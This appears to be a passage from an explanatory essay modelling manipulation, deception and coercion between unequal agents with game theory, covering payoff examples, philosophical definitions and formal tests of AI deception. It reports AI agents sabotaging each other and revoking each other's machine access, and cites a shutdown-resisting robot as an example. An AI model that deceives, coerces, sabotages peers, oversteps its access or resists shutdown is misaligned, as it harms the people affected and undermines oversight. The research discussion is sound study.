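# Modelling manipulation and coercion between agents under information and power imbalances

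## Two unequal agents: the basic ideas

Manipulation and coercion are two ways for one agent, the influencer, to get another, the target, to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system acting for either. Roughly, manipulation is hidden influence on what the target believes or wants, and coercion is a threat that makes refusing worse for the target. Manipulation is easier for an influencer that knows more than its target, and coercion is easier for one that has more power.

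Researchers model manipulation and coercion with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The theory needs only a few ideas, which one small commercial example can introduce.

### A supplier and a buyer

A supplier's agent offers a component to a buyer's agent at a price of 60. A sound component is worth 100 to the buyer and a faulty one is worth nothing. The supplier's agent knows from factory records whether the component is sound, but the buyer's agent does not. The supplier has already made the component and has no other customer for it, so it gains the full 60 from a sale. The supplier also ships the buyer other parts. That trade earns the buyer 30 and the supplier 20, and the supplier's agent can stop the shipments at any time.

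A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. Here payoffs are amounts of money, set to zero for the outcome where the buyer refuses the component and the other deliveries continue. The buyer gets 40 from buying a sound component and −60 from buying a faulty one.

The buyer's agent cannot tell whether the component is sound, so it weighs each payoff by its probability. Suppose it knows that half of such components are sound. That starting probability is its prior belief, and its expected payoff from buying is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60) = −10. Refusing gives zero, so it refuses. Buying would break even if the agent thought the component was 60 percent likely to be sound.

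Evidence can get it there. Say the buyer's agent has a bench test that sound components pass 90 percent of the time and faulty ones 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 components, 45 of the 50 sound ones pass, and so do 15 of the 50 faulty ones. A component that passes is therefore sound with probability

P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Buying now has an expected payoff of 15, so the agent buys. After a failed test, the probability drops to 5 in 40, or 12.5 percent, and the agent refuses. Revising a prior in this way is called Bayesian updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the general rule that an agent who learns some evidence should replace its prior for a statement with the probability of that statement given the evidence. A Bayesian agent always updates this way and then takes the action with the highest expected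 payoff. Few real agents do, but the ideal helps separate what an influencer can do to a perfect reasoner from what it can do only to one that makes mistakes.

In the next version of the example, there is no bench test, and the supplier's agent announces that it will stop the other deliveries if the buyer refuses. Each side needs a strategy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a specification of what the player will choose each time it has to choose. The table lists the payoffs for each pair of strategies, with the buyer's first.

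| | Supplier stops deliveries if refused | Supplier keeps delivering |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer buys** | −10, 60 | −10, 60 |
| **Buyer refuses** | −30, −20 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Two cells of the table are equilibria. In the top left, the buyer gives in because refusing would cost it 30 instead of 10, and the supplier never has to act on its threat. In the bottom right, the buyer refuses and the supplier continues the deliveries because stopping them would cost it 20. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium occurs, because the buyer's choice depends on how likely it thinks a stoppage is. It does better to give in if it puts that chance above one third, since a one-third chance of losing 30 is as bad as the 10 it expects to lose on the component. The central problem in the theory of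 threats is whether the buyer has any reason to expect a stoppage that would also hurt the supplier.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down, so in the only equilibrium both pick 0 and get 2 each. This happens even though both agents want nearly the same thing as the people they serve. Giving every agent good goals is therefore not enough to make their dealings go well, and in the supplier case the agents' goals are further apart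 to begin with. Even if each agent serves its owner faithfully, one owner may still be frightened into buying a faulty part.

### Two kinds of advantage

The supplier's agent has two things the buyer's agent lacks, and they work on different parts of the calculation.

The supplier's agent has an information advantage, meaning that it knows something relevant to the decision that the other agent does not, in this case about the component. An agent can use an information advantage to change the target's beliefs. If the supplier's agent forges a passed bench test, the buyer's belief that the component works rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the payoff it expects rises from −10 to 15. The forgery does not change the component, and a buyer that ends up with a faulty one still loses 60.

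Having more information does not always benefit an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a used car, following a famous argument by the economist George Akerlof. The seller of a good car wants the buyer to know it is good, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so a sale that would have suited both may never happen. Similarly, in the component example, a buyer at 50 percent refuses sound parts along with faulty ones, and each sound part refused costs the buyer 40 and the supplier 60. An honest supplier's agent would gladly give up its information advantage if it could do so believably, for instance by paying for an outside inspection.

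An agent has a power advantage if it can impose greater losses on the other agent, or would lose less if they failed to agree. The supplier has this advantage because it controls the other deliveries. A power advantage works by changing the target's payoffs. The supplier's threat lowers the buyer's payoff from refusing from zero to −30, but leaves the buyer's belief about the component at 50 percent. Power in this sense is relative. The buyer could also threaten to cancel its other orders, but the supplier would then lose 20 and the buyer 30, so the supplier is better able to withstand a dispute.

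An honest inspection report would remove only the supplier's information advantage, and a second source for the other parts would remove only its power advantage. The two advantages also reinforce each other, because a smaller threat is enough to coerce a buyer that doesn't know the component is faulty. If the buyer thinks the component is 50 percent likely to be faulty, the supplier can force the sale with any credible threat of a loss greater than 10. If the buyer knows the component is faulty, the threatened loss would have to exceed 60, so threatening a stoppage that costs the buyer 30 would fail.

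An influencer can also turn an information advantage into power over the target's payoffs. Suppose the supplier's agent works out from the order history that the buyer is short of cash, and threatens to tell the buyer's bank. If the bank's reaction would lower the buyer's payoff by 30, the threat puts the same −30 in the table as stopping the deliveries did. The buyer already knows the secret, but the threat has force because the bank does not. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make such threats easier, and give the example of exposing private information gathered by AI surveillance tools.

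Power can in turn produce ignorance. A more trusting buyer, with a prior of 70 percent that a component is sound, would buy untested for an expected payoff of 10. If it runs the bench test first, 72 percent of components pass, and 87.5 percent of those are sound. Buying only the components that pass has an expected payoff of 19.8, so the test is worth 9.8 to the buyer. If the supplier's agent says it will make its other deliveries, worth 30 to the buyer, only if there is no test, a buyer that believes this gives up the test. The supplier then sells every component instead of 72 percent of them, without anyone having lied.

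Control over an agent's source of information about the world works in a similar way. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. As the lying increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while its Mythos 5 model stayed near 85 percent. The listeners could detect the lies only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. If a buyer's agent gets all its facts about a component from the supplier, it has no second report to compare them with.

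### Why the question arises for AI

The supplier case is close to current practice. Many AI agents are now LLM agents, which are large language models given a goal, tools and the ability to act over several steps. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade press article, reports that agents are already negotiating supplier contracts while companies work out how much authority to give them. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written for the software vendor Salesforce, points out that most research has looked at one agent serving one user, and that the harder problem for business is two agents from different organisations with competing incentives. Researchers have also begun to study negotiations between unequal agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer's agent knows the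 demand for the product and the seller's agent does not, the reverse of the case above.

Such agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained for 69 employees over their belongings and closed 186 deals without human intervention. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This suggests that people whose agent is outmatched may not be able to tell from the deals they get. It is not evidence of manipulation, since a better bargainer can get better prices without hiding anything.

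Developers also put some agents in charge of others. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic in which one lead assigned tasks to 999 helpers, which had instructions to check with it when a task was unclear. A higher-ranked agent can also see more than the agents below it. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, compared teams whose manager agent could reject a worker's output with teams whose manager could only comment. The manager with authority reviewed the team's whole shared record after every step, while the one without it reviewed only the latest piece of work. A worker that ignored an order would have faced no penalty, so this authority did not change the workers' payoffs. Any obedience came from how the models respond to instructions,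 and a model of power based only on penalties would not account for it.

Unequal power seems to strain cooperation even without threats. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulated four LLM agents with unequal rights to draw on a shared resource and found that their cooperation was fragile.

In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues include both advantages in a broader account of what can go wrong between AI agents. They distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that ought to compete. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, starting with information asymmetries. They argue that better models will not necessarily remove these asymmetries, because agents hold back information when it benefits them, however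 capable they are.

They classify coercion as a form of conflict on their map, but it fits a little awkwardly. They define conflict as an outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. A threat that the supplier carries out meets this definition, since both sides would have preferred the deliveries to continue. A threat that works does not meet it, so anyone who looks only for waste will overlook successful coercion. The buyer loses 10 and the supplier gains 60, but no other cell in the table is better for one without being worse for the other.

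### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Whether an AI agent would exploit its advantages depends partly on the agent's own properties. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, proposes studying these properties one by one instead of testing agents in another classic game. Her list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has five clusters: basic motivations, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategic intelligence. Persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception fall under communication and commitments. Exploitability, or how easily others can take advantage of the agent, falls under strategic intelligence and matters most for the buyer.

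Many of these properties can be read as either capabilities or propensities. A capability is what an agent can do, and a propensity is its tendency to do one thing rather than another. Tilli gives the example of deception, where being able to deceive is distinct from being inclined to. The supplier's agent would need a different test for each. To measure its capability, a tester orders it to force the sale and checks whether it can compose a threat that works. To measure its propensity, the tester tells it only to sell components, leaves the control over deliveries within reach, and counts how often it makes threats without being asked. An agent could do well on either test and badly on the other.

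Tilli warns against reading too much into good behaviour. An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals can look cooperative merely because it never notices a chance to cheat. The propensities of current models also largely reflect training to be helpful and harmless, which agents built for other purposes may not get.

Another of Anthropic's experiments from 2026 shows both properties. The company asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies sabotaged each other's work, and in many runs one of them ended the fight by revoking the others' access to the machine. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though some of those truces came only after one copy had locked the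 others out. Anthropic concluded that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

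## What counts as manipulation, deception and coercion

A tester who counts how often an agent threatens or deceives others needs a rule for what to count. Researchers often do without one. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39 percent of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Short definitions that work in most cases are:

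- Persuasion changes a target's choice by giving it information, arguments or framings, without lies or threats.
- Manipulation is influence on a target's beliefs, preferences or choices that looks intended and is hidden from the target.
- Deception, which is one form of manipulation, causes a target to believe something false in a way that looks intended.
- Coercion changes a target's choice by threatening or imposing costs on the options the influencer dislikes.

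The disputes are mostly about whether manipulation has to be hidden, what makes a machine's behaviour look intended, and how to decide whether a proposal makes the target worse off.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is the most detailed attempt to define manipulation by AI systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider systems that influence people without their designers intending it, and describe four factors that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

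A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person. But an incentive to influence someone is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video recommender that earns a reward of 1 whenever its user watches. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches this preference or is addictive. A recommender that always matches the preference earns 1 every time, and so does one that always shows addictive videos. Both earn their reward through the user's behaviour, so looking for an incentive to influence the user is not enough to distinguish them. A system can also manipulate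 people without any such incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

The intent criterion is meant to distinguish systematic behaviour from accidents. A system that tries random actions during training may once do something covert and harmful that its reward happens to favour, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure this.

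Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to sort forms of influence. Influence that the person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they do not. This rule for coercion seems too broad, because it includes an advertisement that a shopper sees through and resents, even though nobody has coerced the shopper. Covertness is also hard to measure by asking people, who may misunderstand how a system works or say yes because the question suggested it.

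The last factor, harm, requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. People change their views without any AI system, so someone has to estimate which changes would have happened anyway and then judge which of the others are bad. Some hidden influence also seems to do good. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. But a definition that ignored both harm and covertness would count a tutoring program as manipulative for choosing exercises that help students learn. It seems best to keep covertness in the definition and assess harm separately.

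Many philosophers would object to keeping covertness in the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential account of the first kind, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. This fits subliminal messages and most deception, but not nagging, peer pressure or guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative and which are hard to miss. Some defenders reply that the motive has to be hidden even if the influence is not, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has no hidden motive either.

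The other two groups of accounts each explain cases that the other does not. On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or an excessive feeling of guilt. This explains Iago's treatment of Othello but not the case of the teenager. On pressure accounts, a manipulator makes refusal worse for the target without going as far as coercion, as when a doctor will clearly be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms. This explains the doctor and the teenager, but not Iago. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers all three cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases only resemble typical examples to varying degrees.

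Modellers have good reason to classify pressure as coercion and hidden influence as manipulation, because each term then corresponds to one part of the target's calculation. Nagging and sulking change the target's payoffs, as a small threat would, while trickery changes its beliefs. However, this classification makes the nagging teenager mildly coercive, which is not how most people talk. Recent work on AI has also kept the emphasis on hiddenness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious, and treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

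Michael Klenk has proposed a test that requires neither hidden influence nor a plan to mislead. On his view, as Noggle describes it, a manipulator is careless, in that it influences someone without regard to whether its method shows them real reasons for doing what it wants. This test suits software well. A program that tries thousands of page layouts and keeps the ones that sell most takes no account of the customer's reasons, and may well settle on layouts that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But Klenk's test would also seem to catch the recommender that matches its user's taste, because that system too is optimized only for viewing time. If so, the test does not distinguish the helpful recommender from the addictive one, and is too coarse for comparing AI agents.

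### Deception and the test of intention

Deception has a more exact definition, which Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and applies it to a small war game.

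In the game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the defender knows which it is. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 if it attacks a weak defender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if there is no attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

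In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by defending, because this keeps the attacker away. It would get only 1 by retreating.

Whether this is deception depends on what the attacker believes and what the defender intends, both of which are defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. The attacker does not attack the weak defender, just as it would not if it had seen that the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

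Ward and colleagues build their test of intention in three steps. In the first, an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen. Under this test, means to an end also count as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if nobody could switch it off.

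The second step handles agents with several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough by itself. Guaranteeing her only the deduction would not make keeping her money just as good, so by the simple test she did not intend to get it. The refined test uses a set of outcomes, all of them needed, that would make the alternative just as good if guaranteed together. For Alice, that set contains all three reasons but not the newsletter that the charity also sends her.

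The third step deals with outcomes that come about by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, but some signals never arrive, and a submarine that receives none picks a direction at random. If that submarine sails into a minefield, the spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it. The test therefore applies the guarantee only in circumstances where the outcome was part of the reason for acting, and again leaves out any superfluous ones.

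Suppose the attacker in the war game is certain not to attack. A weak defender then gets 3 by retreating and 2 by defending. Averaged over both types, the honest policy of defending only when strong earns 3.0, and the policy of always defending earns 2.9. The defender would therefore rather be honest when the outcome is guaranteed, so it intended to prevent the attack.

An agent deceives a target about a statement if the agent intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it. A weak defender that defends meets all three conditions.

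This notion of belief is loose. The defender always defends, so seeing it defend gives the attacker no information, and a Bayesian attacker still puts the chance that the defender is strong at 0.9. That probability is correct, and holding off is the attacker's best choice, even though the defender is in fact weak. On this definition, an agent can deceive a perfect reasoner without changing the reasoner's probabilities, by withholding a signal that would have given the agent away.

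The definition covers true statements that mislead. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. The speaker wants you to conclude that the flight is dangerous but does not believe it is. If you stay home because you reach that conclusion, all three conditions hold. A test that only checks whether statements are true would miss this case.

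The reverse case is a false statement that leads to a true belief. Suppose the supplier's agent from the earlier example forges a passed bench test for a component that happens to be sound. The buyer's agent correctly believes the component is sound, so the supplier's agent has not deceived it about that. But the supplier's agent has deceived it about whether a test took place, provided the buyer would have refused the component had it known there was no test. Whether we find deception therefore depends on which statement we assess, and someone who checks only whether buyers end up with sound parts will miss the forgery.

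An agent that withholds a fact is harder to classify. The more trusting buyer, for example, thinks a component is 70 percent likely to be sound and buys it without a test, while the supplier's agent knows that it is faulty and says nothing. The supplier's agent intends the sale, since it could just as well disclose the fault if the sale were guaranteed. The buyer also acts as though it had observed a sound component, so the silence meets the formal definition of deception. It is less clearly deception in the ordinary sense, because the supplier's agent did not cause the false belief and only left it in place. Negotiators also often keep facts to themselves, such as the highest price they would pay, and nobody calls that deceptive because each side expects it of the other. It is reasonable to say that silence deceives when the target has grounds to expect disclosure, for instance because the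 law or a standing agreement requires it, since the target will then take silence to mean that there is nothing to disclose.

Other researchers leave intention out of their definitions of deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as an AI system sending a signal that leads the receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system. This definition avoids arguments about what machines intend, and it suits someone who wants to know how much harm a system does. It would also count a web template that labels every component "tested", even if nobody chose the label to mislead. Because it requires a signal, it does not clearly cover silence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to establish whether a model chose a behaviour because it would mislead someone.

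The phrase "looks intended" is a compromise between these positions. Ward and colleagues give two versions of their intention test, one based on the agent's own model of the world and the other only on how its behaviour adapts. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changed circumstances. Real systems don't always do so, so the test can provide evidence about their intentions but can't settle what they are.

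### Coercion: worse off than what?

Most modern accounts of coercion go back to an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, an entry by Scott Anderson, an influencer coerces a target if and only if:

1. the influencer aims to keep the target from taking some action;
2. the influencer communicates a claim to the target;
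3. the claim indicates that if the target takes the action, the influencer will bring about a consequence that makes it less desirable than not taking it;
4. the target finds the claim credible;
5. the target does not take the action;
6. part of the target's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The supplier's threat to stop its other deliveries meets all six conditions if the buyer gives in. The action is refusing the component, which the threat makes worse for the buyer than buying it. If the buyer refuses anyway, the fifth condition fails and Nozick would say that the supplier only attempted coercion. Anderson notes that this may be a poor place to draw the line, since whether a threat works may depend only on the target's mood. Someone who tests AI agents has a further reason to count attempts, because a threat that fails against one target may succeed against the next.

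Nozick's conditions also leave out direct force. When one of the program-writing agents in Anthropic's experiment revoked the others' access to the machine, it left them no choice to influence, so it did not coerce them in Nozick's sense. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) opposes this view and defines coercion as the use of a power to enforce decisions about what others do, with force and threats as two ways of using it. This definition seems closer to what an overseer of AI agents would worry about, though only threats raise the question of how a target should respond.

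The third condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose the supplier's agent says that the factory will close unless it sells more components, which would end the other deliveries. If this is true and the agent has no control over it, the agent is giving a warning, and the buyer is better off having the information. If the agent would stop the deliveries itself, it is making a threat. The words may be the same in both cases, so a tester has to find out who controls the consequence. A false warning is deception. An empty threat that works is both deception and coercion, at least by Nozick's conditions, which require that the target find the threat credible but not that the influencer be able to carry it out.

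The hardest part is specifying the comparison that makes a proposal a threat. "I will do this unless you do that" describes both a robbery and an ordinary sale, in which the seller keeps the goods unless the customer pays. The usual answer is that carrying out a threat would leave the target worse off than some baseline, while carrying out the "unless" part of an offer would not. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, whereas the seller is making an offer because people who don't pay normally don't get the goods.

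Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. That can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can give different answers. He illustrated this with two cases. In one, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. In the other, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a drug dealer refuses to supply an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults someone.

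| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Robber demands a wallet at gunpoint | threat | threat |
| Slave owner will skip the daily beating in return for a task | offer | threat |
| Dealer will cut off a regular customer unless he commits an assault | threat | offer, as nobody is owed drugs |
| Supplier with no duty to deliver will stop unless the buyer takes the component | threat | offer |

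The supplier's case shows that payoffs alone do not determine whether the buyer is being coerced. If the baseline is that deliveries continue, the buyer would normally get 0 by refusing, and the supplier is threatening to lower that to −30. If the buyer has no right to future deliveries, its baseline is −30, and the supplier is offering a package deal that raises the buyer's expected payoff to −10 if it buys the component. The payoff table and the buyer's best choice are the same on both readings. A modeller can therefore predict whether the buyer will give in without deciding whether the supplier has coerced it.

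When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten and the buyer prefers to keep its deliveries, so both face threats. Michael Gorr argued that if the target's preferences decide these cases, they should decide every case. But workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so under that rule, telling them they will lose their jobs if they don't work would be coercive.

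Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. He counts a proposal as coercive if it would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and if the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. A supplier with a contract to deliver would then be making a threat, and whether it coerces the buyer would depend on how badly the buyer needs the parts. This matches many legal judgments, but nobody can identify coercion this way without first settling who owes what to whom. It also makes it awkward to call a just law coercive.

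London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put a related idea into symbols. Let *Q* be the set of lives open to a person before an interaction, *Q′* the set open afterwards, *v* the person's own valuation of a life, and *M* the lives in *Q* that are best by that valuation. One of their two conditions for a morally permissible interaction is that

for every *b* in *M* there is some *b′* in *Q′* with *v*(*b′*) ≥ *v*(*b*).

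An interaction may take options away as long as the person can still live at least as well by their own standards. A robber violates this condition by removing the option of keeping both wallet and life. The slave owner's proposal does not, because it adds to the slave's existing options. The wrong in that case lies in the slave's starting situation. London and Heidari address this separately, treating it as a moral failure to be corrected when people are forced to live below a social minimum. The formula makes the comparison precise, but the starting situation still has to be judged.

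### Offers that are hard to refuse

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance. The person is better off with the job than without it, so this looks like an offer. But if the employer has prevented anyone from building boats, Zimmerman thinks the job should be compared with the life the person would have had without that interference. Compared with leaving the island, the job leaves the person worse off, so the offer is coercive. Anderson suggests that the dispute is largely about words, since the coercion here comes from the employer's control over the boats.

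A harder case is a boat owner who finds a drowning man and demands his whole fortune for a rescue. Say the man has 900,000 and would pay up to a million to live, and the rescue costs the boat owner 1,000. The surplus, or total gain from the rescue, is 999,000. The boat owner takes 899,000 of it, or 90 percent, and the man is still 100,000 better off than if nobody had come.

Zimmerman would call this exploitation, provided the boat owner did not cause the danger. For Wertheimer, whether it is coercion depends on whether the boat owner has a duty to rescue the man. If he does, the proposal is coercive, because he is threatening to leave the man worse off than he ought to be and the man has no reasonable alternative. Joan McGregor rejects baselines and looks at bargaining power. She would call the proposal coercion whatever the cause of the danger, because the man depends on the boat owner,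 who controls whether something terrible happens to him and takes advantage of that control. Joel Feinberg looks at the pressure on the target's will, which is extreme here, so he too could count the proposal as coercive.

McGregor and Feinberg are right that the drowning man has as little freedom to refuse as the victim of a robbery. But their accounts blur a practical difference. The robbery victim would be better off if the robber had never appeared, whereas the drowning man would be dead without the boat owner. A rule that kept robbers away would therefore help their victims, but keeping profiteering boat owners at home would leave people to drown unless someone else came, so limiting the price would be a better remedy. It therefore makes sense to reserve "coercion" for influencers that add a penalty for refusing, withhold something they owe, or create the target's predicament, and to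 call the boat owner's bargain exploitation if he did none of these.

Another way to avoid baselines is to look at the influencer's reasons. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that theories typically need a baseline when they explain coercion by what changes for the target. Grant Lamond instead asks why the influencer makes the proposal. He argues that the distinctive wrong of a coercive threat is proposing something because the target does not want it. Stopping the deliveries would cost the supplier money too, so the only point of announcing it is the harm to the buyer. A supplier losing money on the deliveries might announce the same thing for its own reasons. Lamond's question resembles Ward's test of intention. It may be the most promising question for AI agents, because a tester can change what the target stands to lose and see whether the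 agent still makes the threat.

### When the target is an AI agent

Most of these definitions assume a human target. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, who tested how well AI agents influence one another, argue that two of the usual distinctions do not carry over easily. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Studies of AI influence on people distinguish its forms by covertness, or how aware the target is of the influence, and by control, or how much autonomy the target keeps in its decision.
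2. Whether an AI agent is aware of an influence, or has an autonomy that others can undermine, depends on assumptions about subjective experience and cognitive autonomy in AI systems.
3. Researchers do not yet understand these matters well.
4. A definition meant for measurement should not depend on assumptions that nobody can check.
5. Definitions of influence between AI agents should therefore use something other than covertness and autonomy.

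They leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion needs it. They classify influence by how it changes the target's decision, rather than by covertness and autonomy. In persuasion, the influencer provides information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning. In deception, the influencer introduces falsehoods into the facts the target reasons from. In coercion, the influencer changes the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing penalties. An AI agent may not suffer, but others can disrupt its tasks, damage the tools it depends on and lower its performance scores.

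This approach is useful because the process is often visible in a transcript and the categories match the parts of the target's calculation. The definition of coercion also requires what the strategist Thomas Schelling called the power to hurt. Without that power, Smith and colleagues say, a threat is only a persuasive statement about consequences.

The weak point is the second premise. A target can be aware of an influence in the sense that it has the information that someone is trying to influence it, and how, and can use that information in its decision. This doesn't require it to experience the influence. Ward and colleagues define belief in this way without asking whether machines have experiences, and Smith and colleagues do the same for harm when they replace suffering with damage to an agent's tasks and tools. If that functional version of harm is good enough for defining coercion,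 manipulation should be definable with a functional version of awareness. Smith and colleagues' results include a rough measure of such awareness, since the targets named the coercion in 80 percent of the rejections that followed a threat.

A better measure would tell the target what the influencer is doing and check whether the target's choice changes. Suppose the supplier's agent truthfully reports that the last 200 components passed inspection, but does not mention that the one on offer was not inspected. A tester could run the same exchange again with a note telling the buyer that the supplier's agent selects facts to raise sales. If the buyer now refuses, its earlier choice depended on not knowing this. The same note would do little to weaken a threat, which works only if the target knows about it. The tester would also need to include the note in exchanges with honest sellers, in case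 it makes the buyer suspicious of everyone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a similar design with people, telling users about the manipulation while they talk to a manipulative chatbot and measuring how far their beliefs shift.

Leaving out covertness also makes it harder to separate manipulation from honest argument. Smith and colleagues list manipulation as one technique of persuasion, not as a separate category. To measure deception, they look for statements that the documents in the scenario contradict. The report about the 200 components would pass that check and count as persuasion, as an honest argument would. Yet an agent with an information advantage would be expected to use this kind of influence if it had learned not to lie.

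Smith and colleagues could reply that a target's words are poor evidence of what influenced it. Their targets never gave a threat as the reason for an approval, but the threats might have had an effect that the targets did not report. That is a good reason to test awareness by changing what the target knows instead of asking it, but it does not show that the concept of awareness fails to apply. Their case is stronger for autonomy, because nobody has proposed an equally simple test of whether an AI agent's decisions are its own, especially when its developers trained it to follow instructions. The process definitions do not need such a test, and adding hiddenness to them would make manipulation a separate category again.

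## What a better-informed agent can make another believe

An agent with an information advantage can make claims, follow a reporting rule it has announced, show evidence or say nothing. How much it gains, and who loses, depends on which of these it can do and how well the target understands its incentives. Economists have worked out the main cases, and the supplier example illustrates all of them with slightly simpler numbers.

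The price of the component is now 50, and only 30 percent of components are sound. In units of 50, the buyer gains 1 from a sound component and loses 1 on a faulty one. The supplier gains 1 from any sale, and both get 0 if there is no sale. The buyer should therefore buy only if it thinks the component is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. With no further information it refuses, because buying has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

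### Claims that nobody can check

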